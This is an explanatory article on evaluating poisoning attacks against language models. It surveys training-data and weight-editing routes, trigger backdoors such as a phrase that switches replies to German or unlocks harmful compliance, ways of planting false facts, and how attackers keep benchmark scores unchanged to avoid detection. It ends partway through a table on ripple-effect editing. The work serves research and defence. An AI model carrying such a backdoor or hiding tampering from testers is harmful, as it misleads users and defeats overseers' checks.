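# Evaluating poisoning attacks on language models: factual accuracy and retained capability after tampering

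## What a poisoning evaluation measures

A poisoning attack changes a language model's behaviour by corrupting its training data or by altering the trained model directly. The attacker may want a chatbot to name the wrong capital for a country, overstate the safe dose of a drug, or produce gibberish when a certain phrase appears. Usually the attacker also wants the rest of the model's behaviour to stay the same, because people are unlikely to keep using a model that is visibly broken. Researchers who stage these attacks therefore need evidence that the intended change happened and that little else changed.

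### How a model arrives at an answer, and where an attacker can interfere

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a sound model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and very little on "Berlin". To write an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence, so a researcher can check which of two answers is more probable under the model without having it write either. This comparison needs some care when the answers differ in length.

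Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) explain it loosely as the inverse of the probability of the average token, so a perplexity above 100 means that the average token had a probability below 1%. They count any output above this threshold as gibberish.

All these probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Attackers can alter the weights in several ways, which can change the model's answers.

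The earliest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across more text than anyone can check, much of it from the web. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the periodic snapshots that feed training sets. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, identify another route, the public discussion interfaces on other people's web pages. They also estimate how much planted text survives crawling and filtering. That step is easy to overlook because laboratory experiments typically put the poison straight into the training set, and so measure only its effect once there. The later stages are harder for outsiders to reach. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), an attacker there needs access to some part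 of the training or deployment pipeline that ordinary web users do not have.

Continued pretraining gives an existing model more of the same next-word training on new documents. It takes much less compute than training from scratch, so it is convenient for experiments. *Layer of Truth* (2025), for instance, trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on mixtures containing 10% to 100% poison and followed 52 factual questions through the training. Doses this high are suitable for studying how a model absorbs a falsehood, but they are poor evidence of what an outsider could achieve on the open web. For that setting, Zhang and colleagues allowed their attacker 0.1% of the data.

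Fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions and good responses. Opinions differ on how exposed this stage is to poisoning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that organisations gather these examples from crowdworkers and open-source communities and have trouble vetting them. Zhang and colleagues, however, say that companies often check and curate their private fine-tuning data by hand. Both can be right, because a team that downloads a public dataset runs a different risk from a laboratory with its own annotators.

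Finally, an attacker with a copy of the model can edit its weights directly, without poisoning any training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, and tested the method on 1,025 such facts. They warn that someone could download a model from a shared repository, tamper with it and upload it again for others to use, and they distinguish their method from data poisoning. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish data poisoning, where the victim trains on bad data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training and hands over the resulting model. The difference matters a lot to a defender, because an edited model leaves no bad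 document to find, but less to someone measuring the effect, who has a finished model to test in either case.

### Attacks with a trigger and attacks without one

Many attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch from English to German after a nonsense phrase of three Latin-looking words. Without the phrase, the models continue in English. A tester who does not know the phrase can run many ordinary tests without seeing anything odd.

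An attack that plants a false fact generally needs no trigger. Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, three of which used a trigger string to make the model produce gibberish, leak the prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, belief manipulation, used no trigger and aimed to make the model state falsehoods, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. That change can affect any user who asks about the rivers. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) uses its title phrase for this case, in which false content enters during training and later prompts contain no cue. In other attacks, the type of task acts as the trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) made models insert a chosen word such as "Guatemala" into their output whenever the task was, for example, to write a poem from a title, with no special string in the request.

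How a researcher tests for poisoning depends on whether the attack uses a trigger. A researcher who knows the trigger can run the same prompt with and without it and attribute any consistent difference in the output to the trigger. This comparison isn't possible when a false fact was planted without a trigger. If a model outputs that the capital of France is Berlin, the researcher has to compare it with another model to find out what it would have output without the poison.

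### The condition for a successful attack

An evaluation has three questions to settle. Did the planted behaviour appear where the attacker wanted it? Did it also appear elsewhere, which is spillover? And did the model keep its unrelated abilities? Sun and colleagues give the formal version. Let $S(x)$ equal 1 if the model's output on prompt $x$ contains the attacker's content, and 0 if it does not. A successful attack then satisfies

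$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{target}}[S(x)] \to 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{other}}[S(x)] \to 0,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts drawn from a given set, and the two sets do not overlap. They add a requirement in words: on the other tasks, the quality of the output must remain comparable to that of a model trained on clean data alone.

Spillover and loss of ability are separate failures, so testing for one gives little assurance about the other. For example, a model may start naming Berlin as the capital of many European countries but still do algebra as well as before, or it may lose its ability to do algebra without ever naming Berlin where it doesn't belong.

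The arrows in the formula show a direction but set no threshold for success, so the result depends on how the researcher defines $S$. For belief manipulation, Zhang and colleagues count a success when the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one, whether or not it would write the false answer. Sun and colleagues count a success when the chosen word appears in the generated text. Fendley and colleagues allow values between 0 and 1, so an attack meant to make outputs insulting can be scored by degree. A 90% success rate under one of these definitions is therefore not comparable to 90% under another.

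### Attack success, clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy

Souly and colleagues used three rates to evaluate their language-switching backdoor. Attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model switches language. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it does not switch. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger on which it does not switch. The invented counts below show how to calculate these rates from one test.

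| Prompts | Number tested | German replies, poisoned model | German replies, model trained without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 200 | 184 | 1 |
| Without any trigger | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| With a similar but wrong trigger | 200 | 30 | 1 |

In this imaginary example, the poisoned model has an attack success rate of 184/200, or 92%. Its clean accuracy is 198/200, or 99%, and its near-trigger accuracy is 170/200, or 85%. Spillover is 100% minus each accuracy, so it is 1% on ordinary prompts and 15% on prompts with a wrong trigger. The backdoor works but is imprecise, because the model has learned to react to something broader than the exact phrase. An attacker would want all three rates to be high. A low near-trigger accuracy gives an outsider some chance of finding the backdoor by accident.

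"Clean accuracy" in this sense measures only the language of the reply, so an English reply full of errors still counts towards it. Elsewhere the term means correctness. Fendley and colleagues trace it to work on text classifiers, where it is the share of correct labels on untouched test data. A reported clean accuracy of 99% could be either measure, depending on how the study defines the term.

The rows of the table have to change for an untriggered false fact. Attack success becomes the share of questions about the targeted fact to which the model gives the false answer. Near-trigger accuracy does not apply, because there is no trigger. The closest substitute is accuracy on questions about neighbouring facts, such as the capital of Belgium after an attack on the capital of France. Han and colleagues report a similar measure, called locality, which tracks whether inputs outside the scope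 of the edit keep their old answers.

### Three models to compare

The last column of the table is there because a raw rate can mislead. If the planted word is a common one, such as "birds", an unpoisoned model will sometimes use it in a poem too. Any claim about the poison's effect therefore requires a comparison, ideally of three models. The base model is the model before the training or edit, and the poisoned model is the result. The clean-trained control starts from the same base and goes through the same training, with truthful or neutral material in place of the poison.

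A control model trained on true statements doubles the cost of training, but it is needed because training changes a model even when every sentence in the data is true. In some of Tian and Rizoiu's runs, versions of the open models Llama and Gemma trained on true statements about capitals answered every direct question correctly, yet failed most tasks that required them to write out a choice between two options. Anyone comparing only a base and a poisoned model would have blamed such a failure on the poison.

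Their main experiment matched the truthful and false training sets closely. Both used the same number of rows, in the same positions, with the same sentence templates, schedule and random seed, and they differed only in whether the target sentences named the true or the false capital. They also trained a second truthful model with a different seed to measure how much two truthful models disagree by chance. A separate study of false claims about Australian bushfires used two controls, one trained on corrected versions of the posts and one on neutral background text. The corrected posts isolate the effect of the falsehood, while the neutral text shows the model's output when that training doesn't cover the subject.

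A poisoned model's scores are hard to interpret without a closely matched unpoisoned model for comparison. Souly and colleagues tested three versions of one Llama model on 100 easy science questions. The original got 95% right, a version fine-tuned without poison got 50%, and the poisoned version got 75%. They suggest that the poisoned version may have scored higher than the other fine-tuned one because its training set was more varied, and that both fine-tuned versions lost points partly because they had trouble replying with only an answer letter after training on free-form text. The comparison shows that fine-tuning caused a large loss even without poison, but the poisoned model's 25-point advantage cannot be attributed to the poison alone.

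Sun and colleagues' formal condition calls for a model trained on clean data, but they compared their poisoned models' benchmark scores with those of the original models. A small gap indicates that the poisoned model is still usable. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from the poison and how much from the fine-tuning, and the two effects could in principle cancel out.

### The usual benchmarks

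To check that general ability survived, researchers mostly turn to public tests that already exist. Four names recur.

- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, and takes as the model's answer whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability.
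- HellaSwag, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), presents the start of an everyday scene or how-to article with four possible continuations, of which the three wrong ones are machine-written and selected to fool models while looking silly to people.
- ARC-Challenge is the harder part of a collection of grade-school science questions by Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, and contains the 2,590 questions that both a text-search program and a word-association program got wrong.
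- TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), has 817 questions in 38 categories that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror.

An attacker wants these scores to stay the same because other people check them. Han and colleagues point out that if an attack damaged a model's general performance, a set of standardized tests might reveal that the model had been manipulated.

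An attacker can easily plant a single false fact without noticeably changing a model's benchmark score. MMLU has 14,079 test questions, so if the targeted fact decides one of them, getting it wrong lowers the score by about 0.007 percentage points, too little for a tester to notice. Most facts an attacker might choose will not be in the test. A benchmark can, however, detect collateral damage from clumsy or excessive training. TruthfulQA's questions cover misconceptions that were already common among people, so it can miss a new one that an attacker invents. Its scoring also counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect mark for truthfulness. For this reason, Lin and colleagues also score whether answers are informative.

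## Scoring whether a model has taken up a false fact

One planted fact barely changes a benchmark score, so researchers have to test for that fact specifically, using a test called a direct probe. Direct probes take several forms, and the choice between them can greatly change the result. In one experiment described below, the same poisoned model gave the false answer to 1, 6 or 11 of 12 questions, depending on how the request was worded and how the reply was scored.

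### Ways to ask about one fact

Suppose an attacker wants a model to name Marseille as the capital of France. The researcher can supply the start of a sentence, "The capital of France is", and see how the model completes it, or compare the probabilities of "Paris" and "Marseille" as continuations. The researcher can also ask the model a question and have a program search the reply for either name. Alternatively, a person or a second language model can read the reply and label it as true, false or something else.

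A test that compares probabilities can either show the candidate answers in the prompt or hide them. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared the two formats on Finnish and Norwegian tasks. The cloze format hides the options and scores each full answer as a continuation of the question. The multiple-choice format lists the options under letters and scores only the letters. They judged each format by whether its scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. For models with 2 billion parameters, cloze won 76% of its paired comparisons and multiple choice won 20%, which fits earlier observations that small models have not yet learned to answer by letter. For three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Many poisoning experiments use small models, so a wrong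 letter may reflect trouble with the format rather than the effect of the planted fact.

### Comparing two answers by probability

Candidate preference is the comparison of a true and a false answer by their probability under the model. If an answer $a$ consists of $|a|$ tokens and follows a prompt $q$, its summed log-probability is

$$L(a \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}).$$

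Each term is the log-probability of one token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so $L$ is the logarithm of the whole answer's probability. For a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$, the summed difference is

$$\Delta LL = L(y^+ \mid q) - L(y^- \mid q).$$

A positive value means that the true answer is more probable, and a negative value means that the false one is.

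The per-token mean divides the sum by the number of tokens:

$$\bar{L}(a \mid q) = \frac{L(a \mid q)}{|a|}.$$

Taking the exponential of this mean gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the form that *LUMOS* (2026) uses. Tian and Rizoiu turn the two means into a normalised preference for the false answer:

$$r = \frac{\exp \bar{L}(y^- \mid q)}{\exp \bar{L}(y^+ \mid q) + \exp \bar{L}(y^- \mid q)}.$$

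A value above 0.5 means that the false answer has a higher geometric mean than the true one. Because $r$ compares only these two answers, it is not the probability that the model will write the false one. If the geometric means are 0.009 for the false answer and 0.001 for the true one, $r$ is 0.9, although the model would almost always write something else.

The sum and the mean can rank the answers differently when the answers differ in length. The invented probabilities below are for the question "What is the capital of the United States?", with Boston as the false answer.

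| | "Washington, D.C." (true) | "Boston" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.30, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.244 | 0.400 |
| Summed log-probability | −1.41 | −0.92 |
| Mean log-probability per token | −0.35 | −0.92 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.703 | 0.400 |

The summed difference is −1.41 − (−0.92), or about −0.50, so the false answer scores higher and the attack counts as a success. But the normalised preference is 0.400 / (0.703 + 0.400), or 0.36, which favours the true answer, so the attack counts as a failure.

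The sum better predicts what the model would write here, since sampling would produce "Boston" 40% of the time and "Washington, D.C." 24%. The mean gives the true answer credit for three tokens that are nearly automatic after "Washington" and require no knowledge of capitals. But each extra token lowers the sum, and the sum covers only one spelling, so the equally correct "Washington DC" would add nothing to the true answer's score. If the false answer were the longer one, the sum would make an attack look weaker than it was.

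*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka) uses the summed difference and mistakenly describes the sum as "ensuring comparability across answers of different lengths". Summing favours shorter answers, as EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization*, *OLMES* (2024) and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) all describe. But *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours longer answers, and proposed a score with an explicit assumption about how answer lengths vary.

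The per-token mean also depends on how a model's tokenizer splits text. As EleutherAI points out, two models could assign every string the same probability and still get different scores. Dividing by the number of bytes or characters instead avoids this. Another method takes the answer's log-probability given the question and subtracts its log-probability without the question, which corrects for answers that are common in any context.

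Choosing answers of similar length is simpler than correcting for length afterward. The two-option version of TruthfulQA does this where possible, according to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. Single-token answers such as "yes" and "no" need no correction.

The mistake in *Layer of Truth* probably had a limited effect, because few of its answers had more than one token. Its published examples include the pairs 7 and 8, and cheetah and tiger. The researchers also followed the same pairs through training, and a length penalty distorts the change in a pair's score less than the score's sign at any one point. However, they classified each fact by that sign.

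A yes-or-no score also discards the size of the model's preference. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small open model, on 500 false statements per targeted capital. In 15 of 33 cases, the model still preferred the true capital, so a binary score would count these facts as undamaged. Yet in those cases the false answer's average margin over the true one had risen from −18.4 to −0.15 in log-probability per token, so the true answer's lead had almost vanished. In the other 18 cases, the margin had risen by a similar amount, from −16.4 to +0.30.

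### Grading the answers a model writes

The probabilities a model assigns to two chosen answers do not always match what it writes, so researchers also grade its generated replies. String matching takes the least effort, but it can count a denial as an assertion. For example, a search for "Marseille" would score "The capital is Paris, not Marseille" as a success for the attacker.

A stricter rule can miss cases where the attack worked. Tian and Rizoiu asked a poisoned Llama 3.1 8B for 12 capitals and at first accepted only replies that consisted of a city name. They counted one false answer. When they also accepted complete statements about the capital of the country in question, they counted six false answers in the same replies. When they asked for one factual sentence instead of a city name, 11 of the 12 answers were false. A poisoned Gemma 2 9B gave 11, 12 and 11 false answers on the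 same three measures. Llama looked far more resistant than Gemma under the strict rule, but the two scored the same with the sentence prompt.

They wrote the second rule after reading the outputs, which is usually a reason for caution. But they applied it to every model, and the untouched and truthfully trained versions gave no false answers under any rule.

Strict matching can also bring back the length problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) notes that a grader marks as incorrect any reply it cannot map to an offered option. If long replies are harder to map, the score partly measures length. This matters for poisoning because training often changes the length of a model's answers.

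Human annotators can handle denials and unexpected phrasing. Tian and Rizoiu used six labels for answers about capitals: truth, injected falsehood, conflicting assertions, abstention, other answer and invalid response. Two annotators, who did not know which training each model had received, independently labelled 660 answers and agreed on 656. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.988. All four disagreements were about whether a reply was invalid or a different answer, so none affected the count of true or false capitals.

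Agreement this high depends on a clear question. When the annotators judged whether 240 longer texts about the Australian bushfires responded to the prompt, they agreed on only 126, with a kappa of 0.122. Tian and Rizoiu therefore reported no results based on that label.

A second language model can label thousands of replies cheaply, but it also makes errors. Model judges often favour longer responses, according to studies cited in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026). The paper measures this bias as the difference between a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer and its accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

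### A probability score that followed wording

*Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Fore, Singh and colleagues, 2024), an early study, shows how far these measures can diverge. It fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on false claims about climate change in question-and-answer form, then tested the model on questions with known true answers. One score was the probability of the reference answer, corrected for length by the per-token method above. For another, GPT-4-Turbo compared each reply with the reference and labelled its content as the same, different but compatible, or contradictory.

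| Measure on questions with true reference answers | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reference answer, per token | 0.038 | 0.186 |
| Replies with the same content as the reference | 59.7% | 31.4% |
| Replies that contradict the reference | 6.4% | 41.6% |
| Average length of reply | 159 tokens | 20 tokens |

The labels indicate that the poisoned model had become much less accurate about the climate, but the probability score alone would suggest that it had learned more true facts. Fore and colleagues attribute the rise in probability to wording and style. The original model wrote long replies with numbered lists, while the reference answers averaged about 25 tokens. Training on short claims made short claims more probable, including true ones. Dividing by length could not remove this effect, because the whole style of the answers had changed.

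On a separate set of questions with false reference answers, the probability of the reference answer rose from 0.023 to 0.223, nearly tenfold, while the probability of the true reference answers in the table rose about fivefold. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different questions, but it agrees in direction with the labels.

Fore and colleagues also used the truth ratio, a measure designed to cancel out style. It divides the average probability of five contradictory answers by the probability of a true paraphrase with the same sentence structure, again per token, and subtracts the result from 1. It barely moved, from 0.277 to 0.256. One possible reason is that they set negative values to zero. Once the false versions are on average as probable as the true one, a question scores zero, and further damage cannot lower its score.

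GPT-4-Turbo may have labelled the poisoned model's replies somewhat harshly if it was biased towards longer answers, but that seems unlikely to account for a more than sixfold rise in contradictions. The researchers also read the replies themselves and found plain falsehoods, such as a claim that sea levels had risen by only 4.2 millimetres since 1993.

On unrelated questions about world facts, AlignScore, a smaller model trained to rate factual agreement from 0 to 1, made the opposite error. It gave 0.85 to the original model's long paragraph correctly placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but 0.01 to the poisoned model's equally correct reply, "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France." AlignScore fell by 0.26 across these questions, while the share of replies that GPT-4-Turbo judged to match the reference fell by only 6.8 percentage points. A researcher relying on AlignScore would have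 reported a serious loss of general knowledge when the answers had mainly become shorter.

### Following false facts through training

*Layer of Truth* measures both candidate preference and graded replies, and tracks them over time. The researchers collected general-knowledge questions with well-established answers. GPT-5 proposed a plausible false answer to each question, and people checked it. The researchers then wrote each pair of answers into many passages in the style of social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic text. The full collection covers 212 entities, but the training runs used only 52.

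The experiments continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, for about 12,000 steps. The poison ratio, the share of passages that contained the false version, was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0. The results below cover all four model sizes.

| Poison ratio | Replies with the false answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5–9% |
| 0.5 | 27–33% |
| 0.9 and 1.0 | above 55%, with a peak of about 64% for the 7B model |

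The study's abstract reports over 55% for ratios from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results support that only for ratios of 90% and above.

The training corpus contained only passages about the test items, so each of the 52 facts took up about a fiftieth of the text on average. The ratio is therefore the share of passages about these facts that were false. At 0.1, there were nine true passages for every false one, and at 1.0 there were no true ones. These ratios are not equivalent to 10% or 100% poison in an ordinary corpus, where nearly all the text is about other subjects.

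Replies that matched neither answer counted as ambiguous. They typically made up 25–35% of the total at every ratio, and the researchers conclude that poisoning replaced the true answer rather than making the model more uncertain. This is a reasonable reading, but the share of ambiguous replies could also stay stable if some correct answers became ambiguous while a similar number of ambiguous ones became false. Tracking each question separately would show whether this happened.

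The flips looked sudden, with long stable periods followed by rapid change. But for any single fact, a verdict based on the sign of $\Delta LL$ can only change all at once, even if the margin has been shrinking for a long time. The researchers place the first visible shift under full poisoning at about 1,000 steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. At their stated 1,024 tokens per step, 1,000 steps would be about a million tokens, unless most of each sequence was padding.

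### Readings from inside the model

A language model processes text through a series of layers that each update an internal state. The researchers used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final output step to the state after each layer to get scores for possible next tokens. They subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's, using only the first token of each.

In the 3B model, which has 36 layers, the average reading across the 52 questions fell sharply after about layer 25 when the poison ratio was 0.5 or higher. At the last layer it reached −1.5 at a ratio of 0.5, −4.5 at 0.9 and −7.3 at 1.0. At a ratio of 0.1 it stayed between +3 and +4. Results varied widely between questions. For the fastest animal, where the false answer was "tiger", the poisoned model's reading was still positive at layer 24, in favour of "cheetah", but crossed zero around layer 28 and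 ended at −11.5. For the zebra, which the false passages replaced with the okapi, the reading turned negative at layer 9.

First-token readings can't distinguish between two answers that begin with the same token. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, as many do, two pairs in the study's examples have this problem: 1918 and 1922, and 79 and 78. The difference for such a pair is zero whatever the model has learned.

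The researchers also used activation patching, which copies internal states from a clean version of the model into the poisoned one. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in the upper layers. They take this as further evidence that the damage is late in the network. However, patching the upper layers would probably have some of this advantage wherever the damage was, because a clean state inserted near the end has few poisoned layers after it that could change the answer.

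### Mixed results on other tests

The benchmark results are less favourable than the abstract's claim that the facts change "without degrading overall performance". The table shows changes in score from the base model, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the poisoned models, each range covers the average scores at the four poison ratios.

| Test | 3B, trained without poison | 3B, poisoned | 7B, poisoned |
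|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −0.15 to −0.17 at later checkpoints | −0.12 to −0.16 | −0.21 to −0.27 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.01 to +0.03 | −0.01 to +0.01 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| BBEH Logic | −0.12 to +0.04 | −0.07 to −0.05 | +0.26 to +0.34 |

The 3B models lost about as much on HellaSwag without poison as with it. Even the lowest-scoring poisoned 3B checkpoint was only 0.18 below the base model, against 0.17 for the clean-trained control. *Layer of Truth* nevertheless attributes the HellaSwag losses to poison and calls the loss without poison modest. The 7B models lost more than the 3B models, but they had no clean-trained control, so the cause of the extra loss is unknown.

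The large gain in logic at 7B is also doubtful. The base 7B model scored 0.472, far below the 0.860 of the smaller 3B model, and after poisoning both sizes scored between about 0.73 and 0.81. The base 7B model may have lost marks for something other than logic, such as the format of its answers, which any further training might have fixed. The study reports very small p-values for these changes, but it calculates them from seven or eight checkpoints of the same training run. They are evidence that the change persisted within a run, but a second run could turn out differently.

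Longer replies revealed damage that short answers could miss. When asked to justify their false answers, models at early checkpoints produced fluent explanations, such as that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. Beyond about 1,000 steps, the false answers remained, but the explanations often broke down into repetition or irrelevant chat. One model, asked to explain why Marseille was the capital of France, produced text about planning a long weekend there.

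The researchers also asked about the same facts in Russian. Correct answers became less common in both languages, but the wrong answers in English converged on the planted one, while more of those in Russian were ambiguous. A test that counted only the planted answer would therefore have understated how much correct knowledge was lost in Russian.

### Paraphrases, other answers and a base rate

A model can favour a false fact under one wording but not another, so a single prompt is a poor test of whether the model has taken it up. Tian and Rizoiu used five sentence openings for each capital. With 500 false statements per target, their two smallest models favoured the false capital in 54.5% of cases on the direct measure, but under all five openings in only 30.3%. Reporting both figures shows how often the falsehood can surface and how consistently it does. Studies of edited facts likewise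 score paraphrases separately.

The paraphrases should not give away the answer. When Fore and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write questions for their false climate claims, one of the questions referred to "the conspiracy theory" behind the emphasis on the climate crisis. They reviewed the questions and replaced such cases by hand. The test wordings should also differ from those in the training data, because otherwise a success may show only that the model has memorised a sentence pattern.

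An "other answer" category is necessary because a model can stop giving the true answer without adopting the planted false one. *Layer of Truth* includes a question about the rubber object that hockey players hit, with "puck" as the true answer and "ball" as the false one. The study lists replies in ten formats from the first checkpoint at which the answer had flipped. Five involve a ball. Four describe or name a disc, which matches neither "puck" nor "ball" but is a fair description of a puck. The last, in reply to a request for structured data, is "done and dusted. Time to celebrate." A comparison between only "puck" and "ball" would force every reply into one of those two categories.

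Studies should also report what share of replies give neither the true nor the false answer, because excluding those replies changes the attack rate. If 40% of replies are true, 30% are false and 30% are something else, the attack rate is 30% when all replies are counted but 43% once the others are excluded.

Some wrong answers appear before the attack. The main text of *Layer of Truth* says that the model answered "puck" across formats before poisoning, but three of the ten replies it lists from that stage are wrong. The model answered "no" when asked whether the object was a puck, chose "hockey stick" from a list, and filled in the structured format with "The answer is 42." These replies give a base rate to compare with the errors after poisoning.

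Probability scores also need a base rate. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* finds that both summed and length-normalised scores are sensitive to superficial features of the answer options, so an unpoisoned model may favour a false answer because of those features. Training on unrelated text can also introduce errors. In the bushfire experiments, models trained only on neutral background passages often reported that police had charged 133 people over deliberately lit fires, when the correct number was 24.

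A control model trained on clean data supplies this base rate. In Tian and Rizoiu's tests with 1,000 added statements per capital, the poisoned 0.5B model had an average normalised preference of 0.613 for the false answer. Its truthfully trained counterparts averaged below 0.1 at every dose, so the false statements account for more than 0.5 of the 0.613.

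## Tests on models whose weights were edited

A direct probe can show that a model has learned a false fact, but not what else has changed. The most detailed tests for such side effects come from research on model editing, which aims to correct or update single facts without retraining the model. Like an attacker, an editor needs the new fact to hold under any wording and everything else to stay the same. Editing researchers used false facts in many of their tests because a model is usually unlikely to give a false answer before the edit, so if it gives that answer afterward, the change can be credited to the edit.

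The results from before 2025 are now dated, and many concern old, small models such as GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Researchers still use the tests.

### How an edit changes a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats part of a model's middle layers as a memory that returns a value for a given key. The key is the internal pattern the model produces when it processes a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and the value carries information about that subject. The paper's method, ROME, finds a value that makes the desired answer probable, then changes one weight matrix so that the subject's key returns this value, with as little effect on other keys as possible. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) presents MEMIT, which extends ROME to several layers and many facts at once. Another method, MEND, trains a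 second network to produce the weight changes.

An edit of this kind changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

### The CounterFact scores

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that each pair a false statement with rewordings and with prompts about neighbouring subjects. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the neighbours are other things that really are in Paris. The dataset's three main scores all use candidate preference:

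- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the false answer is more probable than the true one on the prompt used for the edit.
- The paraphrase score is the same share on reworded prompts.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which the true answer is still more probable than the false one.

The invented probabilities below take one edit through all three.

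| Prompt | "Paris" | "Rome" | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in" (used for the edit) | 0.03 | 0.85 | Rome |
| "The location of the Eiffel Tower is" | 0.10 | 0.50 | Rome |
| "To see the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to" | 0.40 | 0.25 | Paris |
| "The Louvre is in" | 0.70 | 0.10 | Paris |
| Nine more neighbours | varies | varies | Paris for seven, Rome for two |

Efficacy is 1/1, or 100%. The paraphrase score is 1/2, or 50%, and the neighbourhood score is 8/10, or 80%. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

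$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{1.0} + \frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{0.8}} = 0.706.$$

The ordinary average would be 0.767. In a real study, researchers average each score over all edits before combining them.

The harmonic mean heavily penalises a method that fails badly on any one score. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact scored 100.0% for efficacy and 97.0% for paraphrases on GPT-2 XL, but only 5.5% for neighbours. The ordinary average of these scores is 67.5%, while Meng and colleagues report an overall score of 14.9%. Their results for GPT-J show the same problem with plain fine-tuning:

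| GPT-J | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% | 25.5% |
| Edited with ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% | 91.5% |

The unedited model already preferred the wrong answer for 17% of neighbours, so ROME's neighbourhood score of 78.9% is a loss of about 4 points, not 21.

This score depends on the choice of neighbours. The older zsRE dataset tests each edit against an unrelated fact, and every method left GPT-2 XL within about one percentage point of its original score of 24.2%, including methods that severely lowered scores on CounterFact's neighbours. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) uses a harder version of the neighbourhood test, which puts the edited statement first: "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". The mention of Rome could also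 change an unedited model's answer, so a fair comparison needs that model's score on the same prompt.

Definitions also need checking. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes the neighbourhood score as the share of correct predictions that the model maintains, but reverses the inequality in the formula. As printed, the formula would give higher scores to edits with more spillover. This is probably a write-up error.

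CounterFact also measures repetition in generated text, but this measure can miss differences that people notice. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They found ROME's texts more consistent with the inserted fact but somewhat less fluent. On GPT-2 XL, the repetition scores were almost identical, at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning.

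### Related facts and chains of facts

If an edit gives Prince another brother, a model's answers to some other questions should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test for such consequences. Its six criteria are shown here for an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

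| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
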